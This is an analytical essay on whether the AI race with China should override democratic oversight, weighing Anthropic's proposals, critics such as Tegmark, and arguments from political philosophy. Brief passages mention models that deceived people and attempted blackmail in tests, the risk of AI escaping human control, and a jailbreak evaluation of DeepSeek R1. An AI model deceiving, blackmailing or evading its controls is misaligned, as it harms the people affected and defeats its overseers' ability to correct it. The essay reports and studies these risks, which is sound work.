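# Whether security competition with authoritarian states must take priority over democratic oversight of AI development

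## The argument and what it needs to succeed

Since about 2017, American officials and technology executives have argued that democracies must build powerful artificial intelligence before authoritarian states, especially China, do. Many also argue that laws and safety requirements that slow the country's developers are too dangerous while the contest lasts. Critics reply that this reasoning lets companies and governments escape the accountability that makes a democracy worth defending. Both sides want free societies to survive the arrival of powerful AI, but they disagree about which should take priority when staying ahead of a rival conflicts with public control over those developing it.

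The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These models can write software, look for weaknesses in computer networks and sift intelligence reports, so defence ministries want them. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) lists military uses already under way in China, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The paper also explains why AI appeals to a government that wants to control its own population. Surveillance and repression have always needed human enforcers, which has limited how far any regime could go, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its Chinese rivals, so its account of the threat needs checking against other evidence, some of which the Chinese government has supplied.

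Democratic oversight means that elected bodies, courts, independent regulators and an informed public can inspect, limit or stop what developers and governments do with AI. A legislature can require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Courts can block an official's order that goes beyond the law. Regulators can demand documents, disclosure rules give journalists and voters information for judging developers and officials, and elections let voters remove officials who made bad decisions. These checks take time, and some reveal information that a company or ministry would rather keep secret.

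### How the claim developed

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for AI with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 target was world-leading theory, technology and applications. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the drafters wanted AI in national defence and in "social governance", where it would track changes in group psychology and help to maintain social stability. They also scheduled AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments for 2025, so the Chinese and American systems differ in whether anyone outside the ruling party can hold the state to account, rather than in whether the state means to regulate AI.

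The drafters also argued that China had to seize the initiative because other developed countries were already pursuing AI for national security, reasoning that American readers would recognise. This is security competition, a rivalry in which each state builds power because it fears what the other would do with an advantage.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies that plan as the source of American fears of losing, and by 2018 a technology executive was citing Chinese competitors to the Senate as a reason for light regulation. The same year, a defence bill created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report, the commission told Congress that the United States had to win the AI competition with China (The Washington Times, 2021). It asked for a fivefold rise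 in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. The NSCAI chapter list also includes one on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights in national security uses of AI, which presents them as part of America's answer to authoritarian government rather than as an obstacle.

A stronger idea spread through Washington after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer, policy circles came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and lasting dominance. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in a July 2024 newspaper essay. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead and share the benefits, or authoritarian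 states would use AI to extend their power, and he saw "no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes the essay at length. Altman also predicted, in a passage reprinted by OODA Loop (2024), that such states would force foreign companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons.

Altman proposed better security, far more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and new ways of setting international norms. None of these requires lawmakers to drop a domestic check, though GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was making a related case in his own essays.

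The Trump administration tied the contest to deregulation. Soon after taking office in January 2025, the president rescinded President Biden's order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan entitled *Winning the Race*. Ford (2025) observed in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan frames AI dominance as a foundation of national security. It also promised to cut "red tape". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning "non-negotiable" in the announcement (White House, 2025). Even so, the plan's priorities included evaluating models and working out how they function internally, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

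### The steps of the argument

These statements supply the parts of what one can call the security-first argument: because democracies must lead in AI to stay free, oversight must give way wherever it slows them. Few people set it out in full. Laid end to end, it runs:

1. Powerful AI gives decisive power over other states to whoever has it first.
2. If an authoritarian state held that power, nobody would remain free to use AI well.
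3. Democracies are ahead and can stay ahead.
4. Oversight slows developers and so shortens the lead, the number of months a rival needs to match the best American models.
5. Therefore oversight must give way wherever it slows developers.

The claim about decisive power has drawn the most direct attack. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks too fast for anyone to win a lasting lead. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and kept its methods private. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly. Competitors had seen that the approach paid off, so they knew where to put their effort. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but they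 think those leads rest on factories and tacit skill that are much harder to copy.

The strongest argument for a lasting lead is that AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. Anthropic writes that this is increasingly happening and expects an advantage in chips to compound into an advantage in models. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and think rivals will catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves. Neither forecast is well enough supported to establish that a lead would be "decisive".

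It is easier to defend the more modest premise that a lead of even a few months could matter a great deal, for example if the new capability is finding ways into another country's power grid. But this premise supports only a more modest conclusion, because a large advantage still has to justify the loss of democratic oversight.

The claim that an authoritarian lead would leave nobody free conflates two dangers, repression at home and coercion across borders. A government can repress its own citizens with models that trail the frontier. By Anthropic's own account, Chinese security agencies built their surveillance of Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live, on facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications. An American lead does little directly for the people there. It might prevent the kind of cross-border coercion Altman described, so the case for giving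 up oversight has to rest mainly on that possibility.

Oversight threatens the outcome only when the lead is small and a short delay would decide who comes first at something important. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at several months or more, with some uncertainty, and thought that action against chip smuggling and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) might extend it to between 12 and 24 months. A three-week safety test does not endanger a lead that long. If rivals copy everything within a few months whatever the leader does, skipping the test gives the leader only a temporary three-week advantage.

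Whether oversight shortens the lead at all depends on the rule. Requiring a licence before every release would slow a developer, but requiring it to send a regulator the test results it already has would hardly do so. Some restrictions on business even lengthen the lead, such as the limits on what American chip companies may export, which both Altman and Anthropic want. Arbel and Tokson point out that American AI companies often lack the security to keep out foreign state hackers, and that pressure to race makes this worse. A law that made developers pause to secure their models might delay them by weeks but prevent a theft that would shorten the lead by months.

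### Why a prerequisite does not settle priority

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow. The premises show that oversight has a drawback, perhaps a serious one, but to conclude that oversight must give way, one must also show that the lead matters more. Supporters usually argue that it does because nothing else a democracy values is possible without security. That may well be true. But if a free society needs both protection from foreign domination and control over its own rulers, it stops being free when it loses either.

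The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known modern statement of the idea that order comes first. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) follows Thomas Hobbes in holding that the "first" political question is how to keep people safe and give them enough order and trust to cooperate. Until a state has some answer, people cannot raise or settle any other political question. A supporter of the security-first argument can accept all of this. But Williams adds that solving the first question is necessary for a state's legitimacy and not automatically sufficient. The state must also avoid becoming part of the problem. A government that terrorises some of its subjects has replaced the old danger with a new one, and it owes them a justification beyond having the power to do so.

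Critics of the race cannot justify democratic oversight with Williams's test alone. He thought there had plainly been legitimate states that were not liberal, and his test does not require a legislature or a court to do the checking.

Henry Shue, an American political philosopher, makes the stronger claim. In *Basic Rights*, Shue (1980) calls a right basic if people need it in order to enjoy any other right. Physical security is basic in this sense, because someone who risks being attacked for speaking or voting does not really have a right to speak or vote. *Security and Subsistence*, the book's first chapter, lists the relevant threats as murder, torture, mayhem, rape and assault. To have security as a right, people need society to guarantee their safety against the usual threats. People with no say over the institutions that protect them lack that guarantee, because they are safe only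 for as long as their rulers choose.

Shue's chapter *Liberty* (reissued in 2020) concludes that much the same argument that makes security a basic right makes political participation equally basic. The chapter opposes the view that poor countries could probably feed their people only by trading away liberties. Shue replies that basic rights are all-or-nothing, with each necessary to the rest.

Some philosophers, including Thomas Pogge, deny that any right is basic in Shue's sense. *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (Yonehara 2021) discusses Pogge's counterexample. Shue's own notes record Mark Wicclair's objection that people could enjoy a right not to be tortured in a country that guarantees them no food. Reason's *Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review, is dismissive about what "participation" amounts to. That last worry matters here because a right to take part in government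 does not settle whether a particular law on AI testing is indispensable. Shue's argument protects the public's ability to control those in power, but not every rule that a legislature passes.

The obvious reply is that participation is worth little to a conquered people. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels, 2005) made the general point after the attacks of September 2001, arguing that people enter the social contract for safety, so safety is a prerequisite of liberty and there is no balance to strike between them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron also took this idea seriously, writing in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009) that if rights are worth nothing without security, it is a mistake to bravely accept more danger for their sake. There is also a real asymmetry, because citizens who lose some control over their own government may win it back at the next election, whereas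 a conquered country may not have one.

Still, the reply shows only that conquest would be terrible, and a supporter of the security-first argument also needs to show that a given check makes conquest more likely. Suppose that dropping a safety rule lowers the chance of foreign domination by *a* and raises the chance of a disaster or an abuse of power at home by *b*. If *F* is the harm of foreign domination and *H* is the harm at home, then on a simple weighing, dropping the rule makes sense only if *a* × *F* is greater than *b* × *H*. A large *F* is therefore not enough to justify dropping the rule when *a* is close to zero.

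One also cannot assume that *H* is small on the grounds that voters can repair the damage later. If AI frees an authoritarian ruler from depending on human enforcers, it could free an elected one too. Meisels reports that Waldron asked for this sort of evidence in 2003, arguing that anyone who wants to curtail a right must show a substantial gain in security, and that the wish to "do something" for an anxious public does not count.

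### Three meanings of priority

"Security takes priority" can mean that it comes first in time, so that democracies secure their lead now and restore full oversight later. This is coherent only if the time to restore oversight comes, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. Williams stressed that the first political question never stays solved. Anthropic disagrees with Arbel and Tokson about most of this subject, but they all say that AI competition has no finish line. Anyone who proposes to postpone oversight would have to name the condition for restoring it and explain why a company or ministry used to working without it would accept it again.

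Priority can also mean that security overrides oversight in every conflict, so that even the slightest gain in lead justifies any loss of public control. Hardly anyone would explicitly endorse this view, although the word "non-negotiable" suggests it. Waldron explains the problem with it in *Safety and Security* (2012). Even if people need security to enjoy their rights, it would be perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to the rights themselves. Waldron grants that security is more than a means to something else, because people value staying alive for its own sake. That gives security great weight, but it must still be weighed against the loss of oversight.

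Some officials compare the risks on each side instead of giving security automatic priority. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. His claim needs evidence about both risks, which an automatic priority for security would not.

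The priority claim is most defensible when limited to emergencies, so that officials may suspend a particular check only when a specific and imminent threat leaves no time for it. The difficulty is who decides that there is an emergency. Kutz, in *Torture, Necessity and Existential Politics*, compares an American administration's claims of emergency power with the theory of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. In Kutz's view, both make the executive more effective by putting power ahead of right. Waldron adds that suspending warrants, hearings and limits on the police gives up part of the way of life that emergency measures are supposed to protect.

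To avoid these problems, an emergency power needs an end date and a court or legislature that can examine the evidence for the threat and judge whether the suspended check actually hindered the response. With frontier AI, that evidence is often classified or held by private companies, so judges and legislators cannot see it unless they already have the right to.

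## Anthropic's case for a lead held by democracies

The fullest case for a democratic lead in AI comes from three essays by Dario Amodei and one Anthropic policy paper, published between October 2024 and June 2026. Amodei and his company accept most of the security-first argument, but not its conclusion that oversight must give way. By June 2026 they wanted Congress to let the government keep dangerous models, including Anthropic's, off the market, and to limit the government's own use of AI.

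### The entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy. He thought it would advance medicine and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but that in a conflict it could help both sides, and that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats in particular. In his view, people who wanted democracy to prevail would have to fight for it.

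Amodei's plan, which he said roughly matched a forthcoming paper from the research institute RAND, was an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, build quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that backed it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the contest than facing a stronger opponent. He called the outcome he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

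The plan goes further than deterrence. Amodei also wanted democracies to open channels of information that autocracies could not block, and he imagined dissidents carrying an AI that advised them on how to bring down a dictator. Corr (2025), a supporter, took this to its natural conclusion in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. He suggested offering China AI's benefits in exchange for restraint towards Taiwan, Japan and India, and then using AI to defeat censorship so that Chinese citizens could build a movement for democracy. Leaders in Beijing could easily read Amodei's essay the same way, and would then see the entente as a threat to their rule, even if its members believed it was defensive.

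### From human enforcers to a two-year lead

Fifteen months later, Amodei explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) why he thought the danger was so great. He asked readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with tens of millions of AI workers that each outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Autonomous drones might carry out orders that human enforcers sometimes refuse, and a model that reads every message in a country could identify dissenters before they organised.

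A state with such a system might also overpower other countries. Amodei argued that nuclear weapons might not deter an attack, because powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also use surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment for a nuclear response. He conceded that all of this may be infeasible, but thought the stakes too high to rely on that. He thought other countries would need comparably powerful AI to build their own defences, and a country that had fallen behind might struggle to develop it.

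Amodei accepts that evenly matched rival powers could still repress their own people, and he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. A lead would help people there only if the coalition used it to change how the Chinese government behaves. Using it that way is also the part of the plan most likely to alarm that government. For everyone else, the case for a lead depends on a speculative account of how nuclear deterrence might fail.

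In its May 2026 paper on 2028, Anthropic argued that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for using it. The same paper gives a reason to doubt this. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability during the economic transition. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. If so, the country that supplies most of the world's AI might set the rules, even if another country builds the best model.

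The company also argues that a close race discourages safety, because developers under pressure release models sooner and test them less, while governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence that Chinese safety practice lags, it reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they don't show that racing is the cause. That would require comparing how developers behave when the gap is wide and when it is narrow, which the company does not do.

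Still, this step reverses the security-first argument. On this view, fear of falling behind weakens oversight, so a comfortable lead is valuable partly because it removes an excuse for dropping safety rules. Amodei had already argued in January that denying China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully while still finishing well ahead. The May paper put the attainable lead at 12 to 24 months and called a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states.

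### Two versions of 2028

In Anthropic's good scenario, American policymakers close the gaps in export controls and disrupt distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 to match the biggest advances of 2028. Most of the world runs on American AI. Democracies use it to repair their networks, their military advantage deters aggression, and the United States has more leverage to bring China into talks on AI and trade. Each gain attracts allies, who strengthen the lead.

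In the bad scenario, Washington fails to act or loosens its controls. Chinese developers rely on smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, and stay only a few months behind. The Chinese government uses their slightly weaker models across the economy and the armed forces more effectively than democracies use theirs. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries, because they are cheap. Chinese military hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

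The bad scenario for 2028 closely resembles the present. When the paper came out, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's, and in the scenario they are still a few months ahead. That lead gives democracies no security advantage in the scenario. But the paper also warns that a state can field a new AI capability within weeks, so a lead of a few months should be worth something. Anthropic's explanation is that China makes better use of what it has. If so, faster adoption at home might do as much good as tighter controls on chips.

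Both scenarios also leave out dangers that Amodei had described in January. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely to misuse AI to seize power, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Neither 2028 scenario includes a leading democracy that turns AI on its own citizens or a leading developer that loses control of its models. The good scenario assumes that democratic values shape the leading systems. Readers who consider only these two futures will find the lead more attractive than Amodei's own list of dangers justifies.

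### What Mythos Preview showed

Anthropic's main evidence that the contest had become urgent was its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic also quoted a Chinese security analyst who compared China's position to sharpening swords while the other side mounted a Gatling gun.

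The company argued that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. Amodei later wrote that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI systems are now tools of national and global strategic importance.

The Firefox result supports that statement. A military could clearly use the ability to find hundreds of hidden flaws before anyone else, and whoever has it first can choose whether to repair the flaws or exploit them. The result is good evidence that a lead of months can matter, but much weaker evidence that a lead would last or that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. The head start was also short. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a public model of the same class in the second week of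 June, about two months after the partners got theirs.

Anthropic, a private company, built a model that it considered dangerous to national security and then decided who could use it first. It may have chosen well, but it had no legal duty to let an independent body test the model beforehand. Amodei cited the model as evidence that the law had to require such testing.

### The oversight half of the proposal

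Through 2025, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. It thought the risks were still too vague for detailed rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei said the risks had arrived. He wanted Congress to regulate the most capable models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, by requiring technical tests before release and letting the government block or withdraw models that fail.

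Qualified third parties would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be government officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model only over those four risks, and Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft.

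In a legislative framework released with the essay, Anthropic (2026) turned this into duties for large developers. As Quartz (2026) reported, the rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The Decoder lists the main obligations:

- a public risk report at least every six months
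- a report to the regulator within 15 days of a serious incident
- at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company
- a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient one

Congress could override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026).

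The power to block releases sets Anthropic's proposal apart from one that OpenAI had published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot stop a deployment. The institute also found that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, such as defined thresholds and institutions to do the assessing, does not yet exist. Anthropic's plan needs competent assessors just as much, and their errors would matter more because a bad assessment could take a product off the market.

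Amodei also wanted limits on how democratic governments use AI. In January he argued that democracies should use it for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considered mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people illegitimate in all cases. He found autonomous weapons harder to judge because they have real defensive uses. His main fear was that they could let a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

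The June essay proposed more specific checks. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, would oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through an "off switch" controlled by judges or a legal review panel, and the government could not use fully autonomous weapons at home. Congress would stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data from private companies and analysing it in bulk. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Amodei thought companies needed checks too, and gave as one example Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

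### Whether the two halves fit together

In principle, the leader can combine export controls with safety tests and stay ahead, as long as the controls slow the rival more than the tests slow the leader. How much the tests slow the leader depends on when they happen. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and each test takes a month. If the developer trains its next model while assessors examine the current one, every model is released a month late, and the lead shrinks by one month in total. If each test also delays the next round of training, each model takes four months instead of three, and the lead shrinks by three months every year. A lead of 12 months or more could last for a while at that rate, but the lead Anthropic estimated in May 2026 might not.

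The essay concerns the testing and release of models, so its proposal would probably shorten the lead by closer to a single month than to three months every year. That makes the proposal easier to combine with a race, but a model can be dangerous before anyone releases it, particularly if it might escape human control or speed up AI research. By January 2026 AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, so a model could help to build its successor while still awaiting an outside assessor's approval for public release. The six-monthly risk reports might catch some of these problems, but only after they had happened. A check during development would guard against them better but shorten the lead further, and Amodei does not say how many months he would be willing to give up.

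The case is also politically weak because a government can adopt the proposals it likes and ignore the checks on power, which appeared in separate documents a month later. The May paper asks the government to tighten controls on chips, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad. None of these measures is a check on American developers or officials, and the paper names political stability as a front of the competition but sets it aside.

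The American record gives reason to worry that a lead over China will not produce regulation. The United States was ahead in 2025, and the president still rescinded the order that had required basic safety reporting. In January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and "judicious regulation", and he blamed the trillions of dollars at stake. That explanation is a problem for his own plan, because if money stops governments from restraining AI, a longer lead gives them time to regulate but no reason to. American companies would also still be racing one another. Amodei proposes a common legal framework to address that domestic race, so his plan depends on legislation whatever happens to the lead.

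### Can anyone control what the leader builds?

Max Tegmark, an AI safety researcher at MIT, was an early critic of the entente. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that the coalition would be racing to build something no one knows how to control. If the West races, he wrote, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called this one a suicide race because both sides lose if either builds an uncontrollable system smarter than people.

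This changes how foreign domination should be weighed against harm at home. If the harm at home includes the death or subjugation of everyone, even a small rise in its probability can outweigh a large gain in security. Amodei cannot dismiss the possibility, since according to Corr, in 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei replies that people who argue powerful AI will inevitably seek power are mistaking a tidy theory for proof, and that models in practice are messier and less focused on a single goal than the theory assumes. But he accepts that models have deceived people and attempted blackmail in tests, and that the danger is real. He does not believe a halt is possible, because authoritarian states would continue if democracies stopped, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement. His buffer is meant to provide the time that Tegmark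 says is missing.

The dispute depends partly on whether a few extra months would help researchers learn to control such systems. Tegmark doubted it because he thought researchers were much closer to building them than to controlling them, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. Export controls can give researchers more time but cannot ensure that they find a solution. The extra time is still better than none, provided developers stop when their methods fail. An enforceable power to block development would partly meet that condition, while a promise by the companies would not.

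Tegmark's alternative was to go ahead at full speed with AI that people can control, and to ban the rest until its makers can show that it is safe. He wanted them to show this with numbers, as jet engine makers must do by quantifying their engines' failure rate. The June proposal moved Amodei closer to this position, since both men now compare AI with aircraft and drugs. But Tegmark would keep a system off the market until its maker proves it safe, and would apply the rule to development as well, whereas under Amodei's proposal a government may intervene once an assessment shows unacceptable risk. When no one yet knows how to measure a danger, that difference could decide whether a system is allowed.

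Tegmark's account of China is less convincing. Seven years before Amodei wrote about an entente, China's leaders had set a target of world-leading AI by 2030, so Western restraint might not have stopped them. Tegmark replies that a country would ban uncontrollable AI for its own sake, without a treaty, as it bans unsafe medicines. That argument holds for China only if its leaders see the danger as he does. Anthropic reports that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about safety, but that their concern has not led to safety practices as good as American ones.

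RAND has since published an alternative to both winning the race and slowing it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' military uses of AI. Much of this would be worth doing whether Amodei or Tegmark is right.

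### Authoritarian, aggressive or open to a bargain

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (2026) disputes Amodei's premise that authoritarian states are the threat. "Authoritarian" describes how a government rules its own people, but other countries need to know whether it is aggressive. The left-wing magazine argues that the United States has a far worse record of aggression than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after September 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look like a threat to another and lead it to arm in turn. The word "entente" itself recalls the alliances that went to war in 1914.

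The magazine is right that repression at home does not by itself show a wish to dominate others. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. But his case also concerns conduct abroad. Anthropic accuses China of hacking companies and government agencies around the world, and Corr points to Chinese aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India. Past restraint is also weak evidence of what a government would do with a military advantage it has never had. Without a free press, independent courts or competitive elections, that government's intentions will be harder for outsiders to judge and its policies harder for its own citizens to reverse.

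That reply makes Amodei's case conditional, because if domestic checks are what make a powerful state safer for its neighbours, the United States is a trustworthy leader only while its own checks work. The magazine's examples of American force abroad suggest that those checks have often failed to restrain foreign policy, and AI that reduces the need for soldiers could weaken them further.

The magazine also understates the objection from the security dilemma. Amodei has proposed building defences, but also denying China chips, achieving military superiority and using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official could understand these proposals correctly and still find them threatening. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but it expects those talks to go best when the United States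 is far ahead.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) thinks that this gets the lesson of the nuclear age wrong. Ryan welcomes the FAA-style proposal but points out that Amodei compares AI with nuclear weapons and then largely leaves out the institutions created in response to them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections bound rivals as well as friends. An engineered virus would not stop at the coalition's borders, so inspectors have to go wherever the danger is, including outside the coalition. States are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification now, with the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks helping to set the standards.

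Ryan himself raises the best counter-argument. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Software may be even harder to inspect. He takes this difficulty as a reason to start early. Amodei could add that his coalition is open to others and that he hopes the whole world will eventually join. He has also called for an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism.

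Anthropic's claim that a lead is a prerequisite for favourable terms remains in dispute. A stronger party plausibly gets better terms, but the weaker party must still be willing to sign them. A government two years behind has good reason to reject any deal that freezes its position, and to suspect that inspections are meant to keep it there. On some subjects, neither side needs a lead to gain from cooperating. China and the United States would both benefit if laboratories everywhere screened orders for dangerous DNA, or if developers warned one another when a model evaded its controls. An agreement to stop building powerful AI is much harder to verify than either of these, and Amodei's doubts about a halt are not a reason to postpone the easier agreements until after 2028.

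### The company's interest

All three requests in the May paper would help Anthropic's business. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, action on distillation would protect its models from imitation, and promoting American AI abroad would help it find customers. A sense of emergency also makes its products look more valuable, as Current Affairs points out. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* (2026). It also filed a draft for a stock market listing in the same month it published its regulatory proposal.

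The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to obtain rules that would mainly hurt open models, which anyone can download and modify. David Sacks made a similar accusation of fearmongering while he was President Trump's AI adviser. The June framework is evidence against part of this charge, because its thresholds exempt small companies and would let the government stop Anthropic's own releases. A company that wanted only to burden others is unlikely to have designed it that way. Still, large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers, and the rules would heavily burden a large company that wanted to give its best model away.

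Amodei has also argued that Anthropic takes some risk by speaking openly, since people had warned him that criticising government policy would bring unfavourable treatment. He reported in January that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. That shows the warnings were wrong at the time, but also that speaking openly had not yet harmed the company much.

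Anthropic's argument could be right despite the company's commercial motive, but that motive is a reason for outsiders to check its claims, especially those that only Anthropic can fully document. These include what its unreleased models can do and how much Chinese developers have taken from its models. The independent evaluators in Anthropic's own framework could check the claims about unreleased models. The May paper proposes no similar check for claims about foreign competitors, although its requests for export controls and action against distillation depend on them.

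### When the leading democracy weakens its own checks

Amodei's case depends on the leading democracy staying democratic, and he has admitted that this is uncertain. In January he wrote that safeguards were gradually eroding in some democracies, and he compared their use of AI to an immune system that can turn on the body. *From Oversight to Coercion* (2026), a philosopher's article for Homeland Security News Wire, goes further, arguing that the Trump administration uses authoritarian tactics by punishing companies that keep safeguards it dislikes. The article also reports that Anthropic dropped the binding principles in its main safety policy during its conflict with the administration. If so, a company's own promises are a poor substitute for law, as Amodei's June proposal implies.

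The Decoder's January article raised a more immediate problem, warning that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy at home, though it did not accuse the company of breaking its own rules. Anthropic supplied Claude to classified government networks through partners that included Palantir, a data analysis company whose software American immigration authorities use to track down migrants. Amodei replies that governments and companies both need checks because neither can safely hold this much power alone. But an administration that can block a model could use that power to punish a company that criticizes it. The June essay asks for protection against this without saying what form it should take. Within days the White House had banned foreign use of Anthropic's newest models, and Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) reported critics' view that the company was getting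 what it had asked for.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) quotes Amodei's statement that "legitimate democratic processes" must govern AI, and objects that no one voted for companies to build machines that could replace people. Amodei's framework gives the public a say, through the government, over which models reach the market, but not over whether to build such systems at all, because he thinks stopping is impossible. If he is right, voters can still decide a good deal about the pace and the safeguards, but competition with China has already taken away their option to stop.

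The coalition is supposed to guard against backsliding. Amodei would require its members to reject AI-powered repression and to have safeguards like the ones he proposes for the United States. But American law does not yet contain several of those safeguards. Agencies can still buy personal data in bulk, for instance. The United States would therefore not yet qualify, although the coalition could hardly exist without it. Amodei would leave each member full authority over its own affairs, and he names no body to decide whether a member still meets the conditions.

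## Control of nuclear weapons in the United States after 1945

The United States faced a similar problem in August 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and Congress had passed no law on who would control them. The army had run the wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, in such secrecy that officials hid its funding in other agencies' budgets. Four committee chairmen approved the money on behalf of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of how legislators oversee secret programmes. Over the following year, Congress moved the programme from the army to civilians and gave some of its members a legal right to the secrets.

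### Two bills

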